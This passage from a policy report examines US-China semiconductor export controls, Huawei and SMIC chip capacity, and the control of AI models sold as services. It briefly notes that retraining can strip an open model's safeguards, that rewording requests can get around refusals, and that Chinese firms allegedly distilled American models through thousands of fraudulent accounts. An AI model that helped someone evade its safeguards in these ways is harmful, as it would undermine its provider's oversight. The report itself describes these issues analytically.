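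Nexperia has since split in practice. The European side makes wafers and is looking for packaging elsewhere, while the Chinese side packages chips and buys wafers from Chinese factories. Wingtech lost 406 million yuan (about $60 million) in the first half of 2026 and blamed the lack of European wafers, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). By mid-November, its shares had fallen more than 70% that year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

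Wingtech and Nexperia are now suing each other, each in its home country. Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan (more than $1.1 billion) from Nexperia and others for carrying out the Dutch restrictions, according to Zhang's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* reports that a court in Dongguan has frozen $318 million of Nexperia's assets, and that Nexperia says the freeze does not affect its daily operations. Nexperia is claiming $2 billion in Amsterdam and accuses Wingtech of building a rival supply chain in China. Wingtech rejects that allegation, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

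On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or pay penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the order has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

Nexperia's chips were a short-term chokepoint, even though Infineon, Onsemi and several others make similar ones and could replace them within a year or two. Carmakers test every component for safety and reliability before they use it, so changing supplier can take months. By common estimates, Nexperia had about 40% of the market for such chips in cars, and its rivals could not replace that much supply at once.

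A stockpile would have cost carmakers very little. Suppose a factory builds 1,000 cars a day, each containing $9 worth of Nexperia chips (300 chips at 3 cents apiece). A six-month supply, enough for 125 working days, would cost about $1.1 million. If the cars sell for $30,000 each, a one-day stoppage delays $30 million of sales. Carmakers had not bought such reserves because they keep stocks low to save money and had little reason to worry about parts this cheap.

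The dispute left neither government with a working company. The Netherlands had legal authority over the head office and the owner's shares, while China had authority over the packaging plant, so either could stop production but restarting it required both. AI servers also contain hundreds of simple power chips, and although server makers can probably switch suppliers faster than carmakers, they would still have to find replacement chips.

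### How well the metal controls worked

Prices show that the controls restricted supply. The price of germanium rose from a little over $1,000 a kilogram at the start of 2023 to nearly $5,000 in September 2025. Late in 2025, yttrium oxide cost about $270 a kilogram in Europe and about $7 in China. A general shortage would have raised both prices, so a gap this wide suggests that the export licences caused it.

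High prices alone do little harm to chipmakers, who need only small amounts. The United States uses about 19 tonnes of gallium a year, which at $700 a kilogram costs $13 million. The controls hurt when a factory cannot buy the metal at all. In 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%. Estimates for a blockade of Taiwan are hundreds of times larger.

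Some buyers got around China's ban on sales to the United States by importing through third countries. In the five months after the ban began, the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, almost as much as in the previous three years combined, according to Reuters. The evidence for germanium is less clear. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, found that American imports of germanium from China fell by about six tonnes in 2024, under the earlier licence system, while imports from Belgium rose by about as much. Belgium has its own refinery, so not all of this was Chinese metal. Rare earth licences apply to every destination, so buyers could not avoid them as easily by using a third country.

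Stockpiles gave the United States limited protection at first. When China began requiring export licences in 2023, the Pentagon had a reserve of germanium but not of gallium. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced a reserve of critical minerals worth about $12 billion.

New refineries will take longer. The dates in the table are those the companies gave when they announced the projects.

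| Project | Product | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Lynas, Malaysia | Dysprosium and terbium | Producing since 2025 |
| Alcoa and partners, Western Australia | Gallium, 100 tonnes a year | End of 2026 |
| Metlen, Greece | Gallium, 50 tonnes a year | Full output in 2028 |
| Korea Zinc, South Korea | Germanium, about 10 tonnes a year | 2028 |
| MP Materials, United States | Rare earth magnets, at a second plant | 2028 |
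| Korea Zinc, Tennessee | Gallium and germanium, alongside zinc | 2029 |

The Australian and Greek plants could weaken China's hold on gallium. The world produced about 760 tonnes in 2024. If both plants reached full output and China's output stayed the same, China's share would fall from 99% to about 83% (752 ÷ 910). That is just below the 85% at which, according to Clayton and colleagues, a target has real options. Gallium is easier to replace than EUV machines because many countries already have alumina refineries, which need only an extra unit to recover the metal. New supplies of heavy rare earths take longer to develop. Japan began funding Lynas in 2011, after China cut off Japan's supplies during a dispute over islands, and Lynas first separated dysprosium 14 years later.

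China can also fight new competitors by selling more. S&P Global's *Rare earth trade détente could undermine Western investments* (2026) cites industry experts who warn that easier Chinese exports could threaten billions of dollars of US government investment. To guard against this risk, the Pentagon agreed in July 2025 to guarantee MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years, nearly twice the market price at the time.

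China's controls worked better as a bargaining tool than as a way to slow American chipmaking. The United States promised to license the H20 while it was seeking magnets, and it suspended the Affiliates Rule after China threatened to control foreign goods. Trump wanted trade deals anyway, so he might have made some of these concessions without the pressure. He has kept the main US controls on chips and machines, and his administration released the remote access rule during the truce. China has therefore been able to delay or reverse particular US measures, but not to end the controls that matter most to Chinese AI companies.

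## China's own chips and how far they replace what is withheld

China has not been able to negotiate an end to the main US controls, so its AI companies need domestic substitutes for much of what they cannot buy. SMIC makes most of these domestic processors. Huawei designs more of them than any other Chinese company and sells them in complete systems. Chinese chips now run popular AI models, but Huawei's output in 2026 will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

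### What SMIC can make without EUV

In August 2023 Huawei released a phone whose processor SMIC made on its 7 nm N+2 process. SMIC's best process in mass production is now N+3, which fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, fits 224 million. SMIC has to print its finest layers by multiple patterning, and Epoch expects its next process to raise density by only about 20%. A teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor found denser circuits than before but still a large efficiency gap (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

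SMIC does not publish its yields. Epoch assumes that 70% of Huawei's small phone processors work, which implies about 0.26 fatal defects per square centimetre. The table applies that defect rate to larger dies, using the yield formula from the discussion of TSMC.

| Die | Area | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone processor | 137 mm² | 70% | About 320 |
| Ascend 950 (two dies per chip) | About 400 mm² | 35% | About 50 |
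| Ascend 910C (two dies per chip) | About 665 mm² | 18% | About 14 |

A wafer would therefore give enough dies for 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. This is probably why Huawei made the dies of the 950, its 2026 AI chip, so much smaller. Real yields may be higher or lower. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's AI chips had risen from about 20% to nearly 40% in a year.

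Low yields and extra exposures make SMIC's advanced chips expensive. In early 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for comparable processes. Its customers have little choice. SMIC was running at 93.7% of capacity when it told them to expect higher prices, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8% of it from China (Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

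Estimates of SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below, made in 2025 and early 2026, ranged from under 20,000 wafers a month to about 50,000. Some analysts count the machines SMIC has bought and calculate how many wafers they could process, which overstates capacity if some machines are not yet running. Others work backwards from finished products, which requires a guess about yield.

The second method estimates SMIC's advanced capacity from Huawei's share of it. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. These need 2.14 million working dies, or about 3,600 wafers a month at 50 dies per wafer. If Huawei also sells 30 million phones with SMIC processors, those take another 7,800 wafers a month. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a Chinese report from July 2026, puts Huawei's share at 43%. If that includes phones, the total is about 26,000 wafers a month (11,400 ÷ 0.43), towards the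 lower end of the range.

Fifteen Chinese AI chip companies want SMIC's 7nm capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider access to it a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. Epoch considers high-bandwidth memory the tightest limit on Huawei. Both views are plausible, because Huawei gets the largest share of the wafers and its smaller competitors divide the rest.

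### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. Many of its dies came from TSMC through Sophgo, and its memory came from South Korea. The Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC and is slower on paper, with a TPP of about 8,000, compared with about 12,000 for the 910C and 15,832 for Nvidia's H100. Huawei accepted a weaker chip so that SMIC could make it in quantity.

The Ascend 950 comes in two versions because HBM is scarce. Before a language model answers, it processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. Huawei built the 950PR for this stage and apparently gave it cheaper memory that delivers 1.6 TB a second. The 950DT, due at the end of 2026, has memory that delivers 4 TB a second, which suits it to writing the answer token by token.

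Nvidia's B300 performs 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations a second as the 950. Epoch assumes that a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, which would give the B300 about 3.4 times as many operations per dollar. For work that depends on memory speed, the two chips are about equal per dollar.

Software widens the gap. Huawei's programming system, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete the training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

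Huawei says it has since trained openPangu-2.0-Pro, a model with 505 billion parameters, entirely on Ascend 910B chips (Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code*, 2026). Another Huawei-led team used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs for post-training, the later stage that refines a model's behaviour, on DeepSeek models with 1.6 trillion parameters (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips*). These projects show that training on Huawei's hardware is possible, but not that China could have made all of that hardware itself, because TSMC made many dies for both chips.

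Running finished models is easier than training them. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950s were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, the system began half of its answers within 277 milliseconds and then wrote about 138 tokens a second for each request. The prompts averaged 98,000 tokens, but DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of that text, so the figures show that the service is fast but are little evidence of how fast the chips themselves are. DeepSeek has not disclosed how many chips it used or what share of its traffic they carry, and the code it released also supports Nvidia's chips.

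Shan and Patel (2026) argue in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek needs Huawei because it cannot buy enough computing power, while Huawei needs a leading developer to find faults and write efficient code. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's system by 2027 or 2028.

Huawei has brought its next chip, the 960DT, forward by nine months to early 2027 (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). But Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei's first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's 2024 B200 is due in late 2028.

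In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack one processor die on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Stacking fits more transistors into a given area without finer printing, and export controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the dies. The main difficulty is yield, because a factory that joins whole wafers before cutting them cannot select the good dies first. If 70% of phone processor dies work, about 49% of stacked pairs would work. For 400 mm² dies with a 35% yield, only about 12% would. Huawei is starting with phone chips and plans the first stacked Ascend for 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors in 2028, on a much denser process.

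### Joining many chips, and the electricity this takes

Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks to work almost as one machine. Nvidia's comparable system has 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack. Each 910C has about a third of a Blackwell chip's performance, but with five times as many chips, the Huawei system does almost twice as many calculations a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. It also draws about four times as much power.

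The next system, due at the end of 2026, connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. Huawei cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed link at that size, so it groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system. Data between distant chips shares busier links, so the system works best if the software keeps most communication local. *Supernodes hold promise to break China’s AI bottlenecks* (Cao, 2026) lists cost, power and scale as the remaining problems with such systems.

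Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, appears to use about three times as much power as Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips for the same amount of computing. It has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, and its computing equipment uses 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. A B200 or B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so if it needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, it uses 0.6 to 0.8 kilowatts per H100 equivalent.

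The extra electricity is a small expense compared with the site's capital cost. At 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, another 1.3 to 1.5 kilowatts running all year costs $700 to $800. Epoch estimates the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 for each H100's worth of computing, so the extra power adds about 1% of that a year. China is also building power plants quickly, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, see this as a way to narrow the gap. Although abundant power makes inefficient chips affordable to run, China still has to manufacture them.

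### What the Chinese state pays for and requires

The central government has set up three national chip funds, with about ¥139 billion in 2014, ¥204 billion in 2019 and ¥344 billion in 2024. Together they come to roughly $95 billion, less than TSMC would spend in two years at the rate it plans for 2026. Local governments also provide investment, land and cheap loans, but the total is hard to estimate.

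In March 2023 the Chinese government reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and the toolmakers AMEC and Naura at the centre of a new self-reliance programme, effectively led by Huawei, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. SMIC's factories can then give the Chinese toolmakers production experience they would otherwise struggle to get.

The state also creates demand for Chinese chips and chipmaking equipment. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. The Financial Times reported the same month that some provinces, including Inner Mongolia, were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres using domestic chips. In December Reuters reported that chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers.

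China met 13.6% of its own need for chipmaking equipment in 2024 and was aiming for about 50% in 2025, according to a CSIS assessment cited in Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing*. Chinese companies make competitive machines for cleaning and for many etching steps, but they are weaker in inspection and weakest in lithography. A factory needs all of these machines, so a high overall share would not make China independent of foreign suppliers.

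In AI chips, too, the domestic share of China's market can rise without any increase in domestic supply. TrendForce expected domestic companies to supply 50% of China's AI chips in 2026, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Suppose China bought one domestic chip for every four foreign ones. If the foreign supply then fell from four to one, the domestic share would rise from 20% to 50%, even though China would have no more domestic chips and fewer chips in total.

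### How the totals compare

Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch's study. The table also uses figures from *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) and data-centre totals from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, is the largest AI data centre in the world.

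| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | Huawei: 1.5 million | Nvidia: 5.9 million |
| Their computing power, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| One leading site, in H100s | Horinger: 81,000 | Colossus 2: about 1.1 million |
| Data centres of all kinds, end of 2026 | More than 24 GW | 56 GW |

China has over 40% as much data-centre capacity as the United States, but Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Chips therefore limit China's computing power much more than buildings or electricity do.

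In an estimate Epoch published in November 2026, Cottier and Bye put the Horinger site at about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips filled the buildings. They estimated that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Their 90% range is the equivalent of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger. Matching Colossus 2 would take about 1.5 million 910Cs, as many chips as Huawei will make in all of 2026.

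Estimates of Huawei's production vary widely. In 2025 the US Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei would make about 200,000 AI chips that year, but Epoch puts the figure at 800,000. Part of the gap may come from how each counted chips with stockpiled foreign parts. Even at the top of Epoch's range for 2026, Huawei's chips would provide only 6% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

Huawei's position could worsen before it improves. Epoch expects it to use up its stock of foreign memory in 2026, and if it then relied only on Chinese HBM, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, a huge increase but still less than Nvidia's output in 2026.

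Besides Huawei's chips, Chinese companies use chips from other Chinese designers, older Nvidia chips, smuggled chips and rented ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that researchers have a reasonable idea of what China makes and buys, but not of what it rents. The gap between the two countries is therefore smaller than 25 to one, but nobody can say by how much. Nvidia also sells chips to other countries, while Google and Amazon add their own to the American total.

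### Whether the controls hold China back or speed it up

Some argue that export controls have slowed China's chip industry, others that they have given it a reason to become independent. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* makes the second case, citing Huawei, which seemed headed for irreversible decline after 2019 but instead replaced much of the American technology it had used. Which side is right depends on what would have happened without the controls, and the answer differs for chips, total computing power and AI models.

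*How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that without the controls, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and bought many more with state money. It would then probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. That may be too optimistic, since Samsung and Intel have had EUV machines for years and still struggled, but SMIC would almost certainly be making better chips than it does now.

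The controls' effect on demand is less clear. Without the 2020 cut-off, Huawei would probably have stayed with TSMC, and SMIC would have lacked its most important customer for advanced chips. Chinese toolmakers would have found it harder to sell to chip factories. So the controls probably made Chinese companies buy more from one another, while leaving them with worse products. Both sides of the debate can be right if one is judging independence and the other performance.

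Export controls can easily get too much credit for China's drive to make its own chips. China came to dominate solar panels and electric cars without pressure from foreign export controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* uses these industries to warn against judging the policy by anecdotes. China also expanded fastest in older kinds of chips, which the controls mostly did not restrict. Its capacity to make them grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025.

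In *Throwing sand in the chips*, a 2026 working paper from the European Commission's research centre, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino tried to measure how the controls affected trade. They followed monthly exports of 32 product groups from 2017 to August 2024 and compared products covered by four rounds of US controls with products and destinations that were not covered, so that general swings in demand would not distort the result.

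US chip exports to China were 21% lower than the comparison predicted. Exports of chipmaking equipment from other places rose 66%, or about $11.45 billion a year. The increase was 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan. US equipment exports showed no statistically significant change.

US controls alone seem to have sent customers to foreign suppliers, as supporters of the MATCH Act would expect. These results do not show that the controls failed, because the trade categories combine the most advanced machines with those for older chips, which the US did not try to block. Much of the increase also came around the time Chinese factories were buying ahead of Dutch and Japanese restrictions. Bonnet and colleagues found that Chinese production capacity grew over the period, but they think long-planned industrial policy probably helped.

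Research on innovation at targeted Chinese companies is mixed. Bonnet and colleagues cite work that found more innovation at those that had relied on American imports. But patent records show fewer and weaker patents at companies on the Entity List, mainly because they lost partners. Patents are a poor guide to progress in chipmaking, since a company can file many without improving a factory's yield.

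The case that controls hold China back is stronger for total computing power. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue in China. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would have the computing power of about 4.6 million H100s, five times that of what Huawei will make. Chinese companies might not have spent that much, and Beijing might have limited purchases to protect Huawei, as it has with the H200. The 600,000 H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong in November have about two thirds of the computing power of Huawei's output for the whole year. Beijing's import policy therefore now causes part of the shortage.

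*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The shortage also limits what China can sell abroad. In 2025, AI Frontiers could find only one announced deal to install Huawei's Ascend chips abroad, for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government retracted it. TechNode reported in December 2026 that Huawei had begun offering Ascend 950 computing to foreign customers through its cloud, which leaves fewer chips for customers in China.

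The effect of the controls is least visible in model quality. AI Frontiers concluded in 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models, and the best Chinese models are still only months behind the best American ones. Without controls, Chinese developers might be level or ahead, since they could run larger experiments. But there is no comparable country without controls, so this effect is harder to estimate than the effect on chip supply.

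### How Chinese models stay close with less computing power

A large gap in computing power can produce a short delay because developers need less of it each year to reach a given result. A rough formula shows the relationship:

delay in years = ln(computing gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective computing)

The computing gap is how many times more computing power the leader uses to train a model than the follower. If more chips let the follower quadruple the computing power of its training runs each year, and better methods triple what each unit of computing can do, its effective computing grows twelvefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gap puts the follower about 11 months behind (ln 10 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years), and a fourfold gap about seven months. A 25-fold gap, like that between Huawei's and Nvidia's output, would put it nearly 16 months behind.

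A Chinese developer doesn't need as much computing power as the whole American industry to compete with its leading developers. Leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A country with few chips can concentrate them on a few training runs, but this leaves fewer for serving customers and testing new ideas, and benchmarks do not measure that shortage. DeepSeek restricted access to its service after the success of its R1 model in early 2025, probably because it lacked the chips to meet demand.

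Efficiency is the best-documented explanation for the short delay. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek and others adapted their models and software to weaker chips. DeepSeek's V3, for example, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, so it needs far less arithmetic than a model of the same size that uses all of them. But American developers can read the same research and apply it to more chips, so efficiency helps Chinese developers keep up but isn't enough on its own for them to take the lead.

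Foreign chips, whether bought legally or rented abroad, explain much more of the performance of Chinese models than domestic chips do. In 2024, China reportedly imported about a million chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, according to AI Frontiers. Epoch notes that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can. The performance of Chinese models is therefore weak evidence that Chinese chips can replace American ones.

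Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can also shorten the delay, because the follower skips some of the expensive search for good training examples. The follower still needs chips to train and run its own model, and it is hard to surpass the stronger model by training mainly on its outputs. Distillation's contribution is the hardest to measure from outside, because developers rarely disclose all the sources of their training data.

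The next two years should show how much each explanation matters. The stock of foreign memory is running out, and since November 2026 the remote access rule has limited large rentals. Efficiency and distillation do not depend on either. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027 and 2028, they probably relied heavily on foreign chips. If they stay a few months behind while Huawei's output remains a few per cent of Nvidia's, limits on chips will have proved a weak way to hold back Chinese models, even if the limits still restrict how many people can use those models.

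## AI models supplied as services, compared with chips

Distillation often starts with a developer paying for a stronger model's answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their best models over a network and keep the weights on computers they control. The companies can therefore decide who uses their models, much as a government decides who may receive controlled chips.

### Publishing weights and selling access

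Some developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own chips, and the developer cannot see who does so or why. Users can also retrain the model, and a small amount of extra training can remove its safeguards.

A provider that keeps the weights can check who a customer is before opening an account, look for signs of misuse, refuse particular requests and end the customer's access. It loses this control over anyone who obtains a copy of the weights. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each fills one terabyte. A connection of 10 billion bits a second can copy that in about 13 minutes (8 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits a second = 800 seconds).

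### Why chips are easier to control than models

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can regulate AI more easily through compute than through data, algorithms or finished models. They give four reasons.

Compute is detectable because large clusters need a lot of power and space. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 2,500 servers in a 20,000-chip cluster draw 25.5 megawatts before cooling. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. An algorithm is harder to withhold once someone has published it, and the paper cites the US government's failure in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method. Compute is quantifiable, since officials can count chips and measure their speed, and its supply is concentrated in a few companies.

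The table gives the paper's ratings for chips and trained models, and applies the same tests to a model sold as a service.

| Property | Chips | Weights | Model as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High: large clusters need big buildings and a lot of power | Low: a copy fits on a few drives | High for the provider, which sees every request, but lower for a government |
| Excludable | High: the holder controls the chip | Medium: the developer can exclude others only while the weights are secret | High: the provider can close an account, though the customer may open another |
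| Quantifiable | High: officials can add up TPP | Low: the size of the file is a poor guide to the model's abilities | Medium: the provider counts tokens for billing, but the total does not show their purpose |
| Concentrated | High: one company makes EUV machines and one foundry makes most AI chips | High: few developers can train the strongest models | High for the strongest models, lower for those a few months behind |

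Chips rate highly for how easily people can be excluded from them, but this depends on who holds the chips. The seller and its government can keep a chip from a buyer only until it is sold, after which the buyer controls it. A company that supplies an AI model as a service keeps the model, so it can withdraw access at any time.

Sastry and colleagues would not rely only on rules about how people use finished models, because running one copy takes so little computing power that regulators could not find every copy, and attackers could steal the weights of a closed model. Training the strongest models takes thousands of chips in one place, which regulators can look for before the model exists. They concede that small, specialised models can be dangerous too, and that monitoring compute could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

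### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put chips and the weights of closed AI models under a single licensing scheme. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warns that advanced models could support cyberattacks and help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. If BIS had controlled only chips, a company could have trained a model in an approved country and then sent the weights to a country that could not have received the chips.

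For AI chips, the rule required a licence for every destination, but exempted most sales to companies from the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands. China still faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries, among them India, Poland and Switzerland, were each allowed 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. That is about 50,000 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. A government that gave the United States security assurances could receive up to twice as much.

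For weights, the rule covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is:

operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold. An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 30,000 of them would need a little over three months to reach the threshold.

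The rule did not cover published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, even if they were above the threshold, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain. The rule would have covered fewer closed models each time a developer, possibly a Chinese one, published a stronger open-weight model. BIS had good reason to include the exemption, because withholding a model achieves little if the same buyer can download a better one.

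BIS also wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights. The rule treated a data centre as a plant and the controlled chips inside as major components, so a model could fall under US law because of the chips it was trained on. A French company that trained a large closed model in France on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to a customer in Brazil.

The same customer could have used the model over a network. BIS (2025) stated that selling access to models, or renting out chips to run them, was "not prohibited" for approved data centres abroad, but it set conditions to stop the weights from leaking. Data centres had to limit how fast information could leave through each interface. If an interface was fast enough to transfer the weights out within six months, it could offer only narrow functions, such as answering requests. For a one-terabyte model, that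 speed is about 64 kilobytes a second (1 trillion bytes ÷ 15.7 million seconds).

These security conditions were probably more useful than the licences. Developers of closed models already treat their weights as trade secrets and have little reason to give them to customers. The greater danger is theft, which licensing does not prevent.

Companies were supposed to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The department also said the rule had harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status", Kharon reports.

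The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another year and a half. BIS removed most of it on 19 November 2026, including the category for model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, according to Morrison Foerster. The United States has therefore tightened its chip controls while dropping its specific control on weights, which it never tested.

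### Checking who the customer is

Without that control, developers mostly decide who can use closed models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese companies had kept getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic was concerned that Chinese law could force these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use its models for distillation.

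Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) describes Anthropic's block as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. OpenAI had already blocked access from inside China in 2024, so Anthropic's new step was to restrict customers based on their ownership.

Anthropic's test resembles the headquarters test for chips, and BIS now also applies that test to large rentals under its remote access rule. Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore would fail both. But breaking an export control can be a crime, while a customer who lies to Anthropic mainly risks losing its account. Anthropic can also change its terms without asking a government, and a customer it turns away can go to a competitor that accepts Chinese-owned companies.

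### One model with two sets of safeguards

A provider can also give different customers different versions of a model. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Organisations that work on beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, and Anthropic verifies them before giving them access.

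OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking skills only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Axios also reports that Anthropic was cautious because an earlier Mythos model needed only 31 minutes in a test to write code that exploited a known flaw in Windows. Defenders can use that skill to decide which flaws to fix first, but attackers can use it to break in.

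Nvidia also sold one design at two levels when it switched off part of the H100's circuitry to make the H20, but those limits were permanent and the same for every buyer. Anthropic can change its safeguards overnight, and it can give a verified hospital in Brazil fuller access than an unknown customer in the United States. Export controls depend heavily on country and ownership, while graded access can depend more on what a customer wants to do.

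Software safeguards are easier to get around than the H20's missing circuits, though, because a user can keep rewording a request until one version works. Safeguards can also block legitimate work, because a request from a security researcher may look exactly like one from a criminal.

### Distillation and the September 2026 advisory

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The US agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. They advise American companies to look for unusual patterns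 of use, share information with one another, and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers.

American developers had made similar accusations in February. According to Just Security, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach, so a provider may have to compare many accounts to notice a campaign.

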